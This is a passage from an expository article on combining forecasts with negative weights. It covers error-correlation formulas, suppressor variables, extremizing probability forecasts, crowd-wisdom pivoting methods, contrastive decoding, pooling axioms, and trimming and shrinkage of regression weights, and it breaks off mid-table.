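According to Wang and colleagues, Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger pools in 1974. Put the variances of the errors on the diagonal of a square table and the covariances everywhere else, and call this matrix Σ. With **1** for a column of ones, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

The numerator determines the signs and relative sizes of the weights. The denominator is a single positive number that makes the weights sum to one, and the error variance of the combined forecast is 1 divided by that number.

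Radchenko and colleagues give an example with three forecasts whose variances are 1, 3 and 5 and whose correlations are all 0.9. The optimal weights are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4. The combined forecast has a variance of 0.46, compared with 1 for the best forecast alone and 2.57 for the simple average. Without the forecast with variance 5, the weight on the forecast with variance 3 goes from −0.2 to −0.63, because it is the only one left to offset the best forecast's errors.

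They also derive a condition for a negative weight in a pool of any size. If you regress one contributor's errors on everyone else's errors, that contributor's weight is negative when the slopes sum to more than one. This amounts to the same test of exaggeration as for Dana and Eli.

This means that, in larger pools, the correlations don't need to be high. Suppose four analysts make independent errors with a variance of 1. A fifth analyst is exactly as accurate as each of them and has an error correlation of just 0.4 with each. The four slopes are 0.4 and sum to 1.6, so the fifth analyst gets a weight of −1/3 and the others get 1/3 each. The combined variance is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for averaging the four and 0.33 for averaging all five. In a pool of two, an equally accurate contributor always gets one half. Here the fifth analyst's error is partly a sum of the other four's errors, and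 subtracting some of it cancels some of them. (If the fifth had simply averaged the other four forecasts and added noise, each slope would be 0.25, the sum would be one, and the weight would be zero.)

### When the error correlation is itself an estimate

So far the standard deviations and correlations have been known exactly, but an aggregator has to estimate them from past forecasts. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that, as a result, signed weights can be unstable, even though they can cancel errors that the contributors share.

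The weights are least stable when two forecasters are nearly equal in accuracy and their errors are highly correlated. Suppose Dana's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with Eli's. Eli's weight is −0.375 if his standard deviation is 1.1 and 1.45 if it is 0.9. Track records are rarely long enough to distinguish these two cases.

Radchenko and colleagues show what a mistake in the weight costs. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts and correct on average, the combined variance rises by the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the gap. With normally distributed errors whose standard deviations and correlation stay the same, one can work out how long the record must be for a fitted weight to beat Dana alone:

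| Eli's standard deviation | Error correlation | Eli's best weight | Reduction in variance | Past forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.33 | 20% | 7 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | −0.375 | 1.7% | about 60 |

The two weights are almost the same size, but one is worth using after seven months and the other only after five years. The size of a negative weight is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps. Seven months is also optimistic for real forecasters, since the overlap in their errors changes as they change their methods.

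The usual precaution is to trim negative weights to zero. Zou and colleagues explain, using a result by Jagannathan and Ma, that a non-negativity constraint has the same effect as assuming smaller covariances than the measured ones. For the original Dana and Eli, the constraint gives Eli a weight of zero. The unconstrained formula would give the same answer if their covariance were 1.0 instead of 1.6 and Eli's variance 2.8 instead of 4, which implies a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.8. That assumption is reasonable if the record is short and the measured 0.8 could be partly luck, but poor if the record is long.

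Radchenko and colleagues argue that trimming helps because it makes the weights less variable, though it adds some bias. They consider zero an arbitrary threshold and propose choosing one from past performance instead. In their three-forecast example, trimming at zero leaves only the best forecast, with a variance of 1. A threshold of −0.1 gives weights of 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1 and a variance of 0.73, so allowing even these small negative weights achieves about half of the possible improvement. In their test on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, the best threshold was often not zero.

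### When both forecasts will probably miss in the same direction

Negative weights can be right even when the errors are uncorrelated. Radchenko and colleagues show this with a framework from Gibbs and Vasnev (2024), *Conditionally optimal weights and forward-looking approaches to combining forecasts*, in which the aggregator has information, such as last month's errors, that helps predict this month's errors.

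Suppose Dana's and Eli's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently, but recent results suggest that this month Dana will be 1 too high and Eli 3 too high. Minimising the expected squared error then means adding the square of each predicted miss to that forecaster's variance, and the product of the two misses to the covariance. Eli's weight is (1 + 1 − 3)/(2 + 10 − 6) = −1/6. The gap between the forecasts again indicates which way both have missed, this time because both are biased in the same direction.

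Giving Eli a negative weight makes poor use of the information, however. The expected squared error is 1.83, barely better than the 2.0 from using Dana alone. An aggregator who expects Dana to be 1 too high and Eli 3 too high can subtract 1 and 3 from their forecasts. Averaging the corrected forecasts gives an expected squared error of 0.5, and Eli's weight goes from −1/6 to +1/2.

Liu and Vasnev prove a general version of this. The best possible correction to any combination is to add its predicted error. If the corrections use the same information, all combinations then give the same forecast, so it makes no difference whether the weights are positive or negative. They apply a rough form of the idea to the 1953 airline forecasts by adding half of each month's combined error to the next month's forecast. In March the simple average was 21 too low, so they raised April's forecast by 10.5,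 which cut the April error from 20 to 9.5. The correction made May's forecast worse, changing the error from −3 to −13. Over the year, the mean squared error fell from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than Bates and Granger got by combining the forecasts.

The proof assumes that the aggregator can predict the error perfectly well from the available information, and Liu and Vasnev warn that a poor prediction can cancel the benefit. In one of their simulations, errors suddenly became much less persistent from month to month. After the change, adding half of the last error made the forecasts 11% worse than leaving them alone, and a correction fitted to past data made them 21% worse.

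Correcting the bias directly therefore seems better when its size is predictable. A negative weight has an advantage when the aggregator knows that Eli overshoots more than Dana but doesn't know by how much either will overshoot this time. No fixed correction would have worked for the weather reports, because the size and direction of the overshoot changed every day. The aggregator could still work it out each time from the gap between the reports.

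### Suppressor variables

Psychologists found the same phenomenon decades before Bates and Granger. Suppose a written exam for mechanics measures both mechanical skill and reading ability, and reading ability is unrelated to how well someone repairs engines. A reading test alone would be useless for choosing mechanics, but subtracting its score from the exam score removes the part that measured reading and leaves a better measure of skill.

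Paul Horst described such predictors in 1941. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), he noticed that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve prediction, and he called it a suppressor because it suppresses irrelevant variation in the other predictors. He expected suppressors to generally have negative weights.

Later authors widened the definition. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) reviews the main types. The reading test is a classic suppressor, which is uncorrelated with the outcome. A negative suppressor, introduced by Lubin in 1957, is positively correlated with both the outcome and the other predictor, yet gets a negative weight when both predictors are in the regression. Eli is a negative suppressor. His forecasts rise when the outcome rises, and someone without Dana's forecasts would be right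 to give them a positive weight.

In 1974 Conger proposed defining a suppressor by its effect on the weights of other variables rather than by its own weight. Eli also meets this definition, because including him raises Dana's weight from 1 to 4/3.

The psychologists' version doesn't need the weights to sum to one. Once the outcomes and both sets of forecasts are rescaled to the same average and spread, Eli's weight is negative if his correlation with the outcome is smaller than Dana's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the correlation between their forecasts. Suppose Eli's forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, which is good by most standards. If Dana's have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome and 0.85 with Eli's, the product is 0.765, which is more than 0.7, so Eli gets a weight of −0.23 and Dana 1.10.

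Pandey and Elliott also describe Walker's 2003 study of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. Level of education had almost no correlation with salary (about 0.01) but got a negative weight once the regression included age and other variables. Including education raised the share of salary variation that the regression explained from 26% to 28% at public institutions and from 22% to 36% at private ones. The increase at public institutions is weak evidence, because adding any variable, even random numbers, can't lower this share on the data used for fitting and usually raises it a little. The larger increase at private institutions is harder to explain this way.

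People tend to remove suppressors early because they look useless on their own. Statistical Horizons' *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* warns against choosing regression variables by their individual correlations with the outcome, and adds that suppression can occur more often than one might expect. The warning also applies to an aggregator who drops the least accurate contributors before fitting any weights. That rule would exclude the version of Eli whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, although including him cuts the variance of Dana's errors by more than half.

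## Subtracting shared information from probability forecasts

Eli got a negative weight because his errors exaggerated Dana's. Forecasters can also overlap without making errors. If they all start from the same public information, a pool that treats each forecast as separate evidence counts that information once per person. Giving the shared information itself a negative weight corrects this.

### Counting the prior once

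Suppose a shipyard delivers one ferry in five late. Fay and Gus both know this, so each starts from a prior of 20% that the next ferry will be late. Fay then hears about an engine problem, and Gus separately hears about a shortage of welders. Either piece of news alone would raise the probability from 20% to 40%, so both forecast 40%.

A probability of 20% means odds of 1/4, and 40% means odds of 2/3, so each piece of news multiplied the odds by (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3. Suppose the two pieces of news are independent evidence, meaning that engine problems are equally common with or without a shortage of welders, both among late ferries and among punctual ones. Someone who had heard both would then have odds of 1/4 × 8/3 × 8/3 = 16/9, or a probability of 64%.

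The general rule takes one more step. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the prior and let eᵢ be the amount that forecaster i's private evidence adds to it, so that the forecast has log-odds Lᵢ = L₀ + eᵢ. The best forecast given everyone's evidence is L₀ + e₁ + … + eₙ. Adding up the n forecasts gives the same evidence but n copies of L₀, so n − 1 of them have to go:

pooled log-odds = L₁ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1)L₀

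For Fay and Gus this is −0.405 − 0.405 + 1.386 = 0.575, or 64% again. Each forecaster has weight one and the prior has weight −(n − 1), so the weights sum to one. Without the subtraction, the pool gives 31%, which is lower than either forecast even though both heard bad news. A simple average gives 40%, as if the second piece of news added nothing. If the prior is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the subtraction makes no difference, which is why the yes-or-no judges did not need it.

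The prior in this formula reflects all the information the forecasters share, including recent news. Suppose a newspaper reports a strike that doubles the odds of a late ferry, and both Fay and Gus read it. Each forecast rises to 57%. If the aggregator also updates the prior, from 20% to 33%, the pool rises from 64% to 78%, which correctly doubles its odds. If the aggregator leaves the prior at 20%, the pool rises to 88% because the strike is counted twice.

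The rule is just as sensitive to the assumption that the private evidence is independent. It would pool ten forecasts of 40% into 99.98%, even if all ten forecasters had heard the same story about the engines and the right answer were still 40%.

### Extremizing

Forecasters call it extremizing when an aggregator averages the forecasts and then pushes the average further from some starting point, usually 50%. If the starting point is the prior and the push is by a factor d, the result is

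average + (d − 1)(average − prior) = d × average − (d − 1) × prior

Extremizing by any factor d above one gives the prior a negative weight. On the log-odds scale, d = 1 gives a plain average, which is right if the forecasters all have the same information, and d = n, where n is the number of forecasters, is the rule for independent evidence.

Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% treats 50% as the prior. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so the negatively weighted prior drops out of the formula. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, for example, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) pool language models with a log-odds formula that has no term for the prior. Leaving out the prior can cause large errors if it is far from 50%. Doubling the average log-odds of Fay's and Gus's forecasts moves the pool from 40% down to 31%, whereas doubling the average's log-odds distance from the 20% prior moves it up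 to 64%.

The right size of the push depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and their forecasts may not show this. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine drawing a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see the drawn coin land heads once, and each gives a 2/3 probability that it is the two-headed one. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should be 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it should be 4/5.

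One model treats information as many small pieces, some favoring the event and some counting against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces, and any two forecasters may have pieces in common. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the information and both say 70%. Under the model, their combined forecast should be 70% if they saw the same pieces, 77% if they had half their pieces in common, and 92% if they had none in common.

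With enough forecasters, the forecasts contain some clues about the overlap. Better-informed people tend to be further from 50%, and people with similar information tend to give similar forecasts. Satopää and colleagues used these clues to set the size of the push separately for each event, without using any past outcomes. They tested this on 123 events, of which 23 happened, using forecasts from 44 "superforecasters" who had been in the top 1% of a large geopolitical forecasting project the year before. Averaging the forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.132, averaging their log-odds gave 0.128, and the model gave 0.123. Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.152. The improvement is encouraging but small, and we can't conclude much from 23 occurrences about whether it would last.

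They also report that teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing. This fits the model, since well-informed people who discuss their forecasts have already used most of one another's information.

### How far to push when the overlap is unknown

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that works tolerably well however much the experts' evidence overlaps. They compare the average of the forecasts with the best possible forecast, which is the one someone who knew all the experts' evidence would make. They score a pooling method by the share of the best forecast's improvement over the prior that it achieves in the worst case.

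Some restriction is necessary, because evidence can be useless until someone combines it. Suppose two experts each see one random bit, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that each expert's evidence is worth less the more evidence one already has. They then get these guarantees:

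| Experts | Trust one at random | Average | Extremized average | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.42 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

The factor never exceeds √3, about 1.73, however many experts there are. This is far below n, the factor that independent evidence would justify, because it must also be tolerable when all the experts have the same evidence. There is a proof that no method can guarantee more than 76% for two experts.

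In their opening example, three models forecast American economic growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, and the historical average is 3%. The forecasts average 1.33%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.42 gives 0.64%, with a weight of 0.47 on each model and −0.42 on the historical average.

A guarantee of 31% with seven experts is weak, and an aggregator who knows something about how the experts' information overlaps should use that knowledge. But the method needs only the forecasts and a prior, with no track record.

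### Asking people what others will say

Often nobody has written down the shared information, so there is no prior to subtract. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) address this by asking each person for their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's estimates.

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 70. Everyone has seen shared evidence that points to 50, and everyone also has private evidence, which averages 70 across the crowd. If people weight the two equally, their estimates average 60. Someone who estimates 60 expects other people's private evidence to average 60 too, and so expects their estimates to average 55, halfway between 50 and 60. The guesses about others are therefore 5 closer to the shared evidence than the estimates are, and the direction of this gap shows which way the shared evidence has pulled the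 crowd's estimates.

Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" adds this gap to the average estimate once, which gives 2 × 60 − 55 = 65 and puts a weight of −1 on the average guess about others. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes adding the gap twice, which gives 3 × 60 − 2 × 55 = 70. This is exactly right here because private evidence has half the weight in people's estimates. If it had a fifth of the weight, the correct answer would require adding the gap five times. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that reasons as the model assumes, adding the gap up to twice never gives a higher expected squared error than the simple average.

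In Palley and Soll's first study, people estimated the chance that a biased coin would come up heads. They saw some flips that everyone else saw too, and some of them also saw flips of their own. There were 72 coins, so the researchers could check the answers against the true biases. Rilling reanalysed the data, with these typical errors (root mean squared error, in percentage points):

| Who saw extra flips | Average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
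|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, each a different set | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Some people, each a different set | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Some people, all the same set | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The smallest gain is in the last row, where the whole crowd has only one extra set of flips between them.

Palley and Soll found that people's answers to both questions drifted towards 50%, probably because people expect coins to be fair. As a result, pivoting helped most when the coin was close to fair and least when it was heavily biased. Extremizing has the opposite pattern. Rilling's version beat the simple average on all twelve datasets, which also covered calorie counts, grocery prices, basketball games and trivia, though for calories the error fell by only 9%.

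For yes-or-no questions, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use a similar idea. They ask people for an answer and for the percentage of others who will agree with it, then pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because they know it is a large, historic city in the state, and they expect almost everyone to agree. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and "no", the right answer, gets more. Each answer's score is its actual share of the votes minus its predicted share, so the prediction has a weight of −1.

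Prelec and colleagues tested their method on 490 items: the capitals of the 50 American states (with three groups of people), 80 trivia questions, 80 skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of 90 artworks (with professionals and laypeople). The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on the state capitals but only 14% on the trivia, where people mostly predicted that answers would split close to 50:50, which gave the method little information.

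The artworks are the clearest case of double counting. Most art sells for less than $30,000, and everyone knows this, so people lean towards a low price when they don't recognize a piece. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same base rate once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

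Both methods depend on people having a reasonable idea of what others think. They are also open to manipulation, since someone can help their favorite answer by predicting that few will choose it. For questions about the future, the surprisingly popular answer is at best the one the available evidence most supports, and that answer may still turn out to be false.

### The same trick with language models

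An aggregator can count how often each pair of language models has agreed instead of asking each model what the others will say. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, built a surprisingly popular rule this way and found that it did worse than a simple majority. In their simulation, four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% answered 10,000 two-option questions. Majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

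Because the models in the simulation err independently, those that agree most often with the rest are the most accurate. Subtracting the predicted votes reduces the influence of these models. With four models, the subtraction affects the result only when they split two against two, and the rule then always gives the answer of the pair that includes the weakest model.

Ai and colleagues also tested an inverse version, which subtracts the votes one would predict if every model had given the other answer. It gives more influence to models that often agree with the rest and always decides ties against the weakest model. It was right 90.5% of the time. On three real datasets, with four models from 2024, it beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

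This is weak evidence about the original rule, because the simulated models share no misleading information to subtract. Real models do share mistakes. On 13,886 exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, majority voting was right 17% of the time and the inverse version only 19%.

### When the result isn't a probability

Extremizing can push a linear pool above 1, just as a negative weight on a contributor can. If the prior is 40% and two forecasters average 90%, extremizing by a factor of 1.3, about what Neyman and Roughgarden recommend for two experts, gives 1.3 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.05. Rilling caps such results at 1. This is risky because it turns a confident forecast into a certain one, and some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong.

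The same weights applied to log-odds give 95%. Pooling log-odds gives a valid probability with any weights, because every real number converts to a probability between 0 and 1.

But a valid probability can still be a bad forecast. Suppose one contributor with a weight of 1.5 says 50%, and another with a weight of −0.5 says 0.1%. The linear pool gives 75%. The log-odds of 50% are 0 and those of 0.1% are −6.9, so the log-odds pool gives −0.5 × −6.9 = 3.45, or 97%. One contributor's near-certain "no" has produced a near-certain "yes", even though the other contributor said 50%. If the second contributor had said 0.01%, the log-odds pool would have given 99%. An aggregator who uses negative weights this large should probably limit how extreme a negatively weighted forecast can be.

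Contrastive decoding, a text-generation method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives negative weight to a weaker language model. Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next word. The method subtracts a much weaker model's log-probabilities from a strong model's, on the theory that the weak model has the same faults, such as repetition, to a greater degree. This favors words with a high ratio of strong-model to weak-model probability, and some of those words are nonsense. A sensible word with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 has a ratio of only 1.3, while a nonsense word with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 has a ratio of 10. The method therefore first discards words whose probability under the strong model is far below that of the model's top choice. Later researchers reported gains on arithmetic problems. For models that describe images, however, a 2025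 analysis by Yin and colleagues attributed much of the apparent gain to side effects, such as a shift towards answering "yes". The method also requires running a second model, and it seems to have remained mostly a research technique.

### Axioms that rule out negative weights

Pooling theorists often start from axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable pool should have, and work out which formulas satisfy them. One such property is that merging outcomes shouldn't matter. If contributors give separate probabilities for light rain and heavy rain, the pool should give the same chance of rain whether it combines the contributors first or adds up the two kinds of rain first. As Genest (1984) showed in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, a pool with this property must have the form

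w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ + (1 − w₁ − … − wₙ)Q

where the P's are the contributors' probabilities and Q is a distribution that doesn't depend on them. An aggregator can use the prior as Q. If the contributors' weights sum to 1.3, the prior gets −0.3, which is extremizing.

Problems arise when the result must also be a valid probability for every possible set of forecasts. If all contributors said 0%, the extremized result would be below zero. For a yes-or-no event, the result is always valid only if the absolute values of the contributors' weights sum to at most one. This rules out extremizing, as well as weights of 4/3 on Dana and −1/3 on Eli.

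The formula can still reverse a forecast. With a weight of −1 on a single contributor and Q at 50%, it turns the contributor's forecast P into 1 − P. If Q gives k outcomes equal chances, the most negative weight that always produces valid probabilities is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.2 for a die. When a contributor is certain of one face, the pool then gives that face 0 and each of the others 1/5, which is the right forecast if the contributor is always wrong.

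A further axiom rules this out too. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* considers pools in which an event's probability depends only on the contributors' probabilities for that event, and which preserve certain unanimous judgments. For a large class of problems, such a pool must be a weighted average. If everyone gives an event a probability of zero, for example, the pool must too, so Q can have no weight. The contributors' weights then sum to one, so if one is negative, the positive weights sum to more than one, and some set of forecasts will take the pool above 100%.

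The axioms make sense for some purposes, such as forming a consensus, where a weight is something like a share of the vote and a negative share would be strange. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, describe their main subject as the formation of consensus beliefs and the use of experts. But even for a consensus, the axioms can be too restrictive. In other work, Genest found that two appealing axioms of group rationality together produce a pool that ignores everyone except one person.

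For prediction, the unanimity axiom is hard to defend when it covers probabilities between 0 and 1. Fay and Gus both say 40%, so a pool that preserves agreement must return 40%, but a passenger deciding whether to book the ferry would want to know that the chance of a delay is 64%. Fay and Gus would both say 64% themselves if they told each other about the engines and the welders. Preserving agreement at 40% suits people who have to settle on a joint position without exchanging their reasons, or who already have the same evidence.

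The alternative is for the decision maker to treat the experts' forecasts as data and use them to update a prior by Bayes' rule. The review *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this the supra-Bayesian approach. When the experts' private evidence is independent, this approach subtracts the prior n − 1 times. There is still good reason to require that the result be a valid probability, and a log-odds pool meets that requirement whatever the signs of the weights.

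## Regression weights for economic forecasts

An aggregator who treats forecasts as data has to know how accurate each contributor is and how correlated their errors are. Economists usually estimate both from past results, which are plentiful because central banks survey the same professional forecasters every quarter. Many of the fitted weights are negative. They also tend to perform badly on new data, and economists have looked for ways to constrain them for decades.

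### Fitting the weights

Granger and Ramanathan's method from 1984 is an ordinary regression. The aggregator lists what each forecaster said in every past quarter and what then happened, and finds the numbers that make the squared errors of this formula as small as possible:

outcome = constant + w₁ × first forecast + w₂ × second forecast + error

The fitted constant and weights are then applied to the next quarter's forecasts. Granger and Ramanathan compared this method with two that omit the constant, one of which also requires the weights to sum to one. On the quarters used for fitting, the version with the constant always has the smallest squared error because it has the fewest constraints. Zou and colleagues show that it also avoids bias when the others don't, but its forecasts vary the most from one sample to another.

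Diebold pointed out in 1988 that when the weights don't sum to one, the combined forecast's errors can persist from one quarter to the next. If the weights sum to 0.9 and there is no constant, for example, the error includes a tenth of the outcome itself, so the errors persist if high quarters tend to follow high quarters.

The bakery example shows the problem with very similar forecasts. The apprentice forecast 20, 40 and 60, his colleague 35, 55 and 75, and sales were 50, 70 and 90. The earlier weights of −1 on the apprentice and 2 on the colleague fit perfectly with no constant. Weights of 0 and 1 with a constant of 15 also fit perfectly, as do −10 and 11 with a constant of −135, so the record gives no basis for choosing among the three. If the apprentice forecasts 40 again on a fourth day and the colleague forecasts 56 instead of 55, the three formulas give 72, 71 and 81.

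### Why similar forecasts give unstable weights

Real forecasts are never perfectly correlated, so a regression always finds one best answer, but it may be a poor estimate. Radchenko and colleagues give the variance of the first weight in a two-forecast regression with a constant:

variance of w₁ = (1/T) × 1/(1 − ρ²) × (variance of the combined error) / (variance of the first forecast)

T is the number of past quarters, and ρ is the correlation between the forecasts, not between their errors. Two people who follow the economy closely will have a high ρ for that reason alone.

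Suppose there are 40 quarters of data and the variance of the combined error is one-fourth that of the first forecast. The table shows the standard error of the weight and how often a contributor whose best weight is 0.1 would get a negative estimate, if the estimates are normally distributed.

| Correlation between forecasts | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Standard error of the weight | Chance of a negative estimate |
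|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.09 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 22% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.25 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.56 | 43% |

The variance of the estimated weight is nearly eight times as large at a correlation of 0.95 as at 0.5. To estimate the weight as precisely at 0.95 as at 0.5, the aggregator would need 308 quarters (77 years) of data. The errors in the two weights have a correlation of −ρ, so they tend to offset each other. The regression therefore estimates the sum of the weights fairly precisely, but not the split between them.

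Winkler and Clemen pointed out this instability in 1992. The extreme case is two forecasters whose errors are perfectly correlated. If the first one's errors are 1% smaller than the second's, the first one's best weight is 100, and if they are 1% larger, it is −100. So among forecasters of similar accuracy, the very high error correlations that justify a negative weight also make it hardest to estimate.

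### Why a simple average often wins

A simple average of forecasts often beats weights designed to be optimal, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed the puzzle to estimation error, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues worked out the theory in *The forecast combination puzzle*.

As with Dana and Eli, a weight that is off by some amount adds the square of that amount, times the variance of the gap between the forecasts, to the expected squared error. An equal weight is off by the distance from the best weight to 0.5, while an estimated weight that is right on average is typically off by its standard error. So the simple average has the lower expected squared error if the best weight lies within one standard error of 0.5.

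If the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.25, using it adds 0.25² = 0.0625 times the gap variance to the expected squared error. The simple average of the two forecasts adds only 0.1² = 0.01 times the gap variance if the best weight is 0.4, but 0.9² = 0.81 times if the best weight is −0.4, which is about 13 times as much as the estimate adds. In that case, the better forecaster alone is a better fallback than the average, because it adds 0.4² = 0.16 times the gap variance.

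This calculation assumes that the error in the weight is unrelated to the forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that if they are related, the combination can be biased even when every contributor is unbiased. For example, if the first forecaster's weight tends to be too high when their forecast is above the other's, the combined forecast will be too high on average.

Smith and Wallis also recommended that anyone who does estimate weights should ignore the covariances and weight each forecaster by the inverse of their mean squared error. This leaves less to estimate and never produces a negative weight. For Dana and Eli, whose errors had variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, it gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a combined variance of 1.31, which is much better than the simple average (2.05) but worse than Dana alone (1.0) or the optimal weights (0.8).

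Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights would have improved little on equal weights. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) compare that possible gain with the loss from estimating the weights. Under conditions favorable to regression, estimating weights that sum to one raises the expected squared error by a fraction (m − 1)/T of its minimum, where m is the number of forecasters and T is the number of periods used for estimation. With 40 quarters of data, that is 5% for three forecasters and 73% for 30.

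The correlation doesn't appear in this fraction. Similar forecasts make the weights erratic, but they also keep the gap between them, which the weights multiply, small. These two effects cancel only while the gap behaves as it did in the past. At the bakery, a one-loaf change in the gap made the three formulas differ by up to ten loaves.

Elliott and Liao measured the gains in practice using forecasts of American economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. They formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 quarters in common. Estimated weights necessarily did better than the simple average on the data used to fit them, but on new data the simple average was more accurate in about half the groups. The forecasters' errors had similar variances and were all positively correlated, mostly strongly, so the best weights could improve little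 on the simple average.

They also find that when the gains from weighting are largest, the best strategy is to discard some forecasters and average the rest. But that result assumes no optimal weight is negative. With five equally accurate forecasters whose errors aren't negatively correlated, the assumption limits the gain over averaging to 0.18 of one forecaster's error variance. Without that assumption, the gain can reach 0.36. Suppose four forecasters make independent errors and the fifth's error is always half the sum of theirs. Weights of ½ on each of the four and −1 on the fifth then cancel the error completely.

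### Trimming, caps and shrinkage

Suppose a regression gives three contributors weights of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4. The aggregator can restrain these in several ways.

The most common way to remove a negative weight is to set it to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to one, which gives the three forecasts weights of 0.64, 0.36 and 0. Alternatively, the aggregator can refit all the weights with none allowed to be negative. Both methods give the same result with two forecasts, but with more, refitting lets the other weights adjust to the loss of the dropped forecast.

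The second remedy uses a threshold below zero. With a threshold of −0.1, the weight of −0.4 becomes −0.1 and the other two shrink in proportion so that all three sum to one, giving 0.71, 0.39 and −0.10. Refitting is possible here too.

Radchenko and colleagues used a simulation to illustrate why a negative threshold can be better. They generated a series in which each value is −0.5 times the previous one plus random noise, so it tends to bounce back and forth. One forecast repeats the latest value, and the other takes a quarter of the value before that. The first forecast tends to have the wrong sign, which makes it useful with a negative weight, and its best weight is −0.29. The simulation estimated this weight a million times, each time from 30 observations.

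The best possible weight gives a mean squared error of 1.107, and a threshold of −0.26 achieved 1.123. A threshold of zero almost always discards the first forecast, leaving the second forecast's error of 1.25. Trimming at zero was also worse than not trimming when the multiplier was from −0.8 to −0.2, though it helped at −0.1 and −0.9.

They prove that, with two forecasts and an estimate of the best weight that is right on average, the best threshold is the best weight itself. Trimming at that threshold corrects every estimate that is too low and leaves alone those that are too high. In practice the best weight is unknown, so the threshold has to come from the data. The aggregator splits past data into an earlier and a later part, fits weights on the earlier part, and keeps the threshold whose trimmed weights forecast the later part best.

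The third remedy is to cap the sum of the absolute weights, a method that Radchenko and colleagues took from portfolio management. Weights of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4, for example, have absolute values summing to 1.8. If the cap is 1.2 and the weights must sum to one, the negative weights cannot total less than −0.1, and the regression determines how that total is divided. In the earlier example of three forecasts with variances of 1, 3 and 5, a threshold of −0.1 gave both of the weaker forecasts −0.1, while a cap of 1.2 gives the weakest −0.1 and the middle one zero. Unlike a threshold, the cap stops many small negative weights from adding up to a large one.

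The last remedy, which Diebold and Pauly proposed in 1990, is to move every weight part of the way towards equality. Going halfway turns 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4 into 0.62, 0.42 and −0.03. How far to move depends on the same comparison as before. If the optimal weight on one of two forecasters is 0.4 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.25, the aggregator should keep only 14% of the estimated distance from 0.5. If the optimal weight is −0.4, with the same standard error, it should keep 93%. Shrinkage therefore allows negative weights but requires more evidence for them.

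### What a constraint assumes about the errors

For Dana and Eli, a non-negativity constraint had the same effect as assuming a smaller covariance. Jagannathan and Ma proved the general result in 2003 for stock portfolios. The same algebra finds the holdings with the least risk, and a negative weight means selling a borrowed stock. For each contributor held at zero, there is a positive number k such that the constraint has the same effect as lowering that contributor's variance by 2k and their covariance with everyone else by k, or by more if the other person is also held at zero. For Eli, k was 0.6.

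A lower limit on the weights tends to help because it effectively reduces the highest measured covariances, which are the most likely to be too high by chance. Conversely, Radchenko and colleagues note that an upper limit effectively raises the measured covariances of contributors with very large weights, which are usually low. A cap on absolute weights has both effects.

Zou and colleagues compared the usual constraints in theory. Looser constraints generally mean less bias and more variance, and they derived how bad the expected squared error can get under each one:

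| Constraint | Limit on the expected squared error | Gives weights of exactly zero? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| Weights sum to one | None | No |
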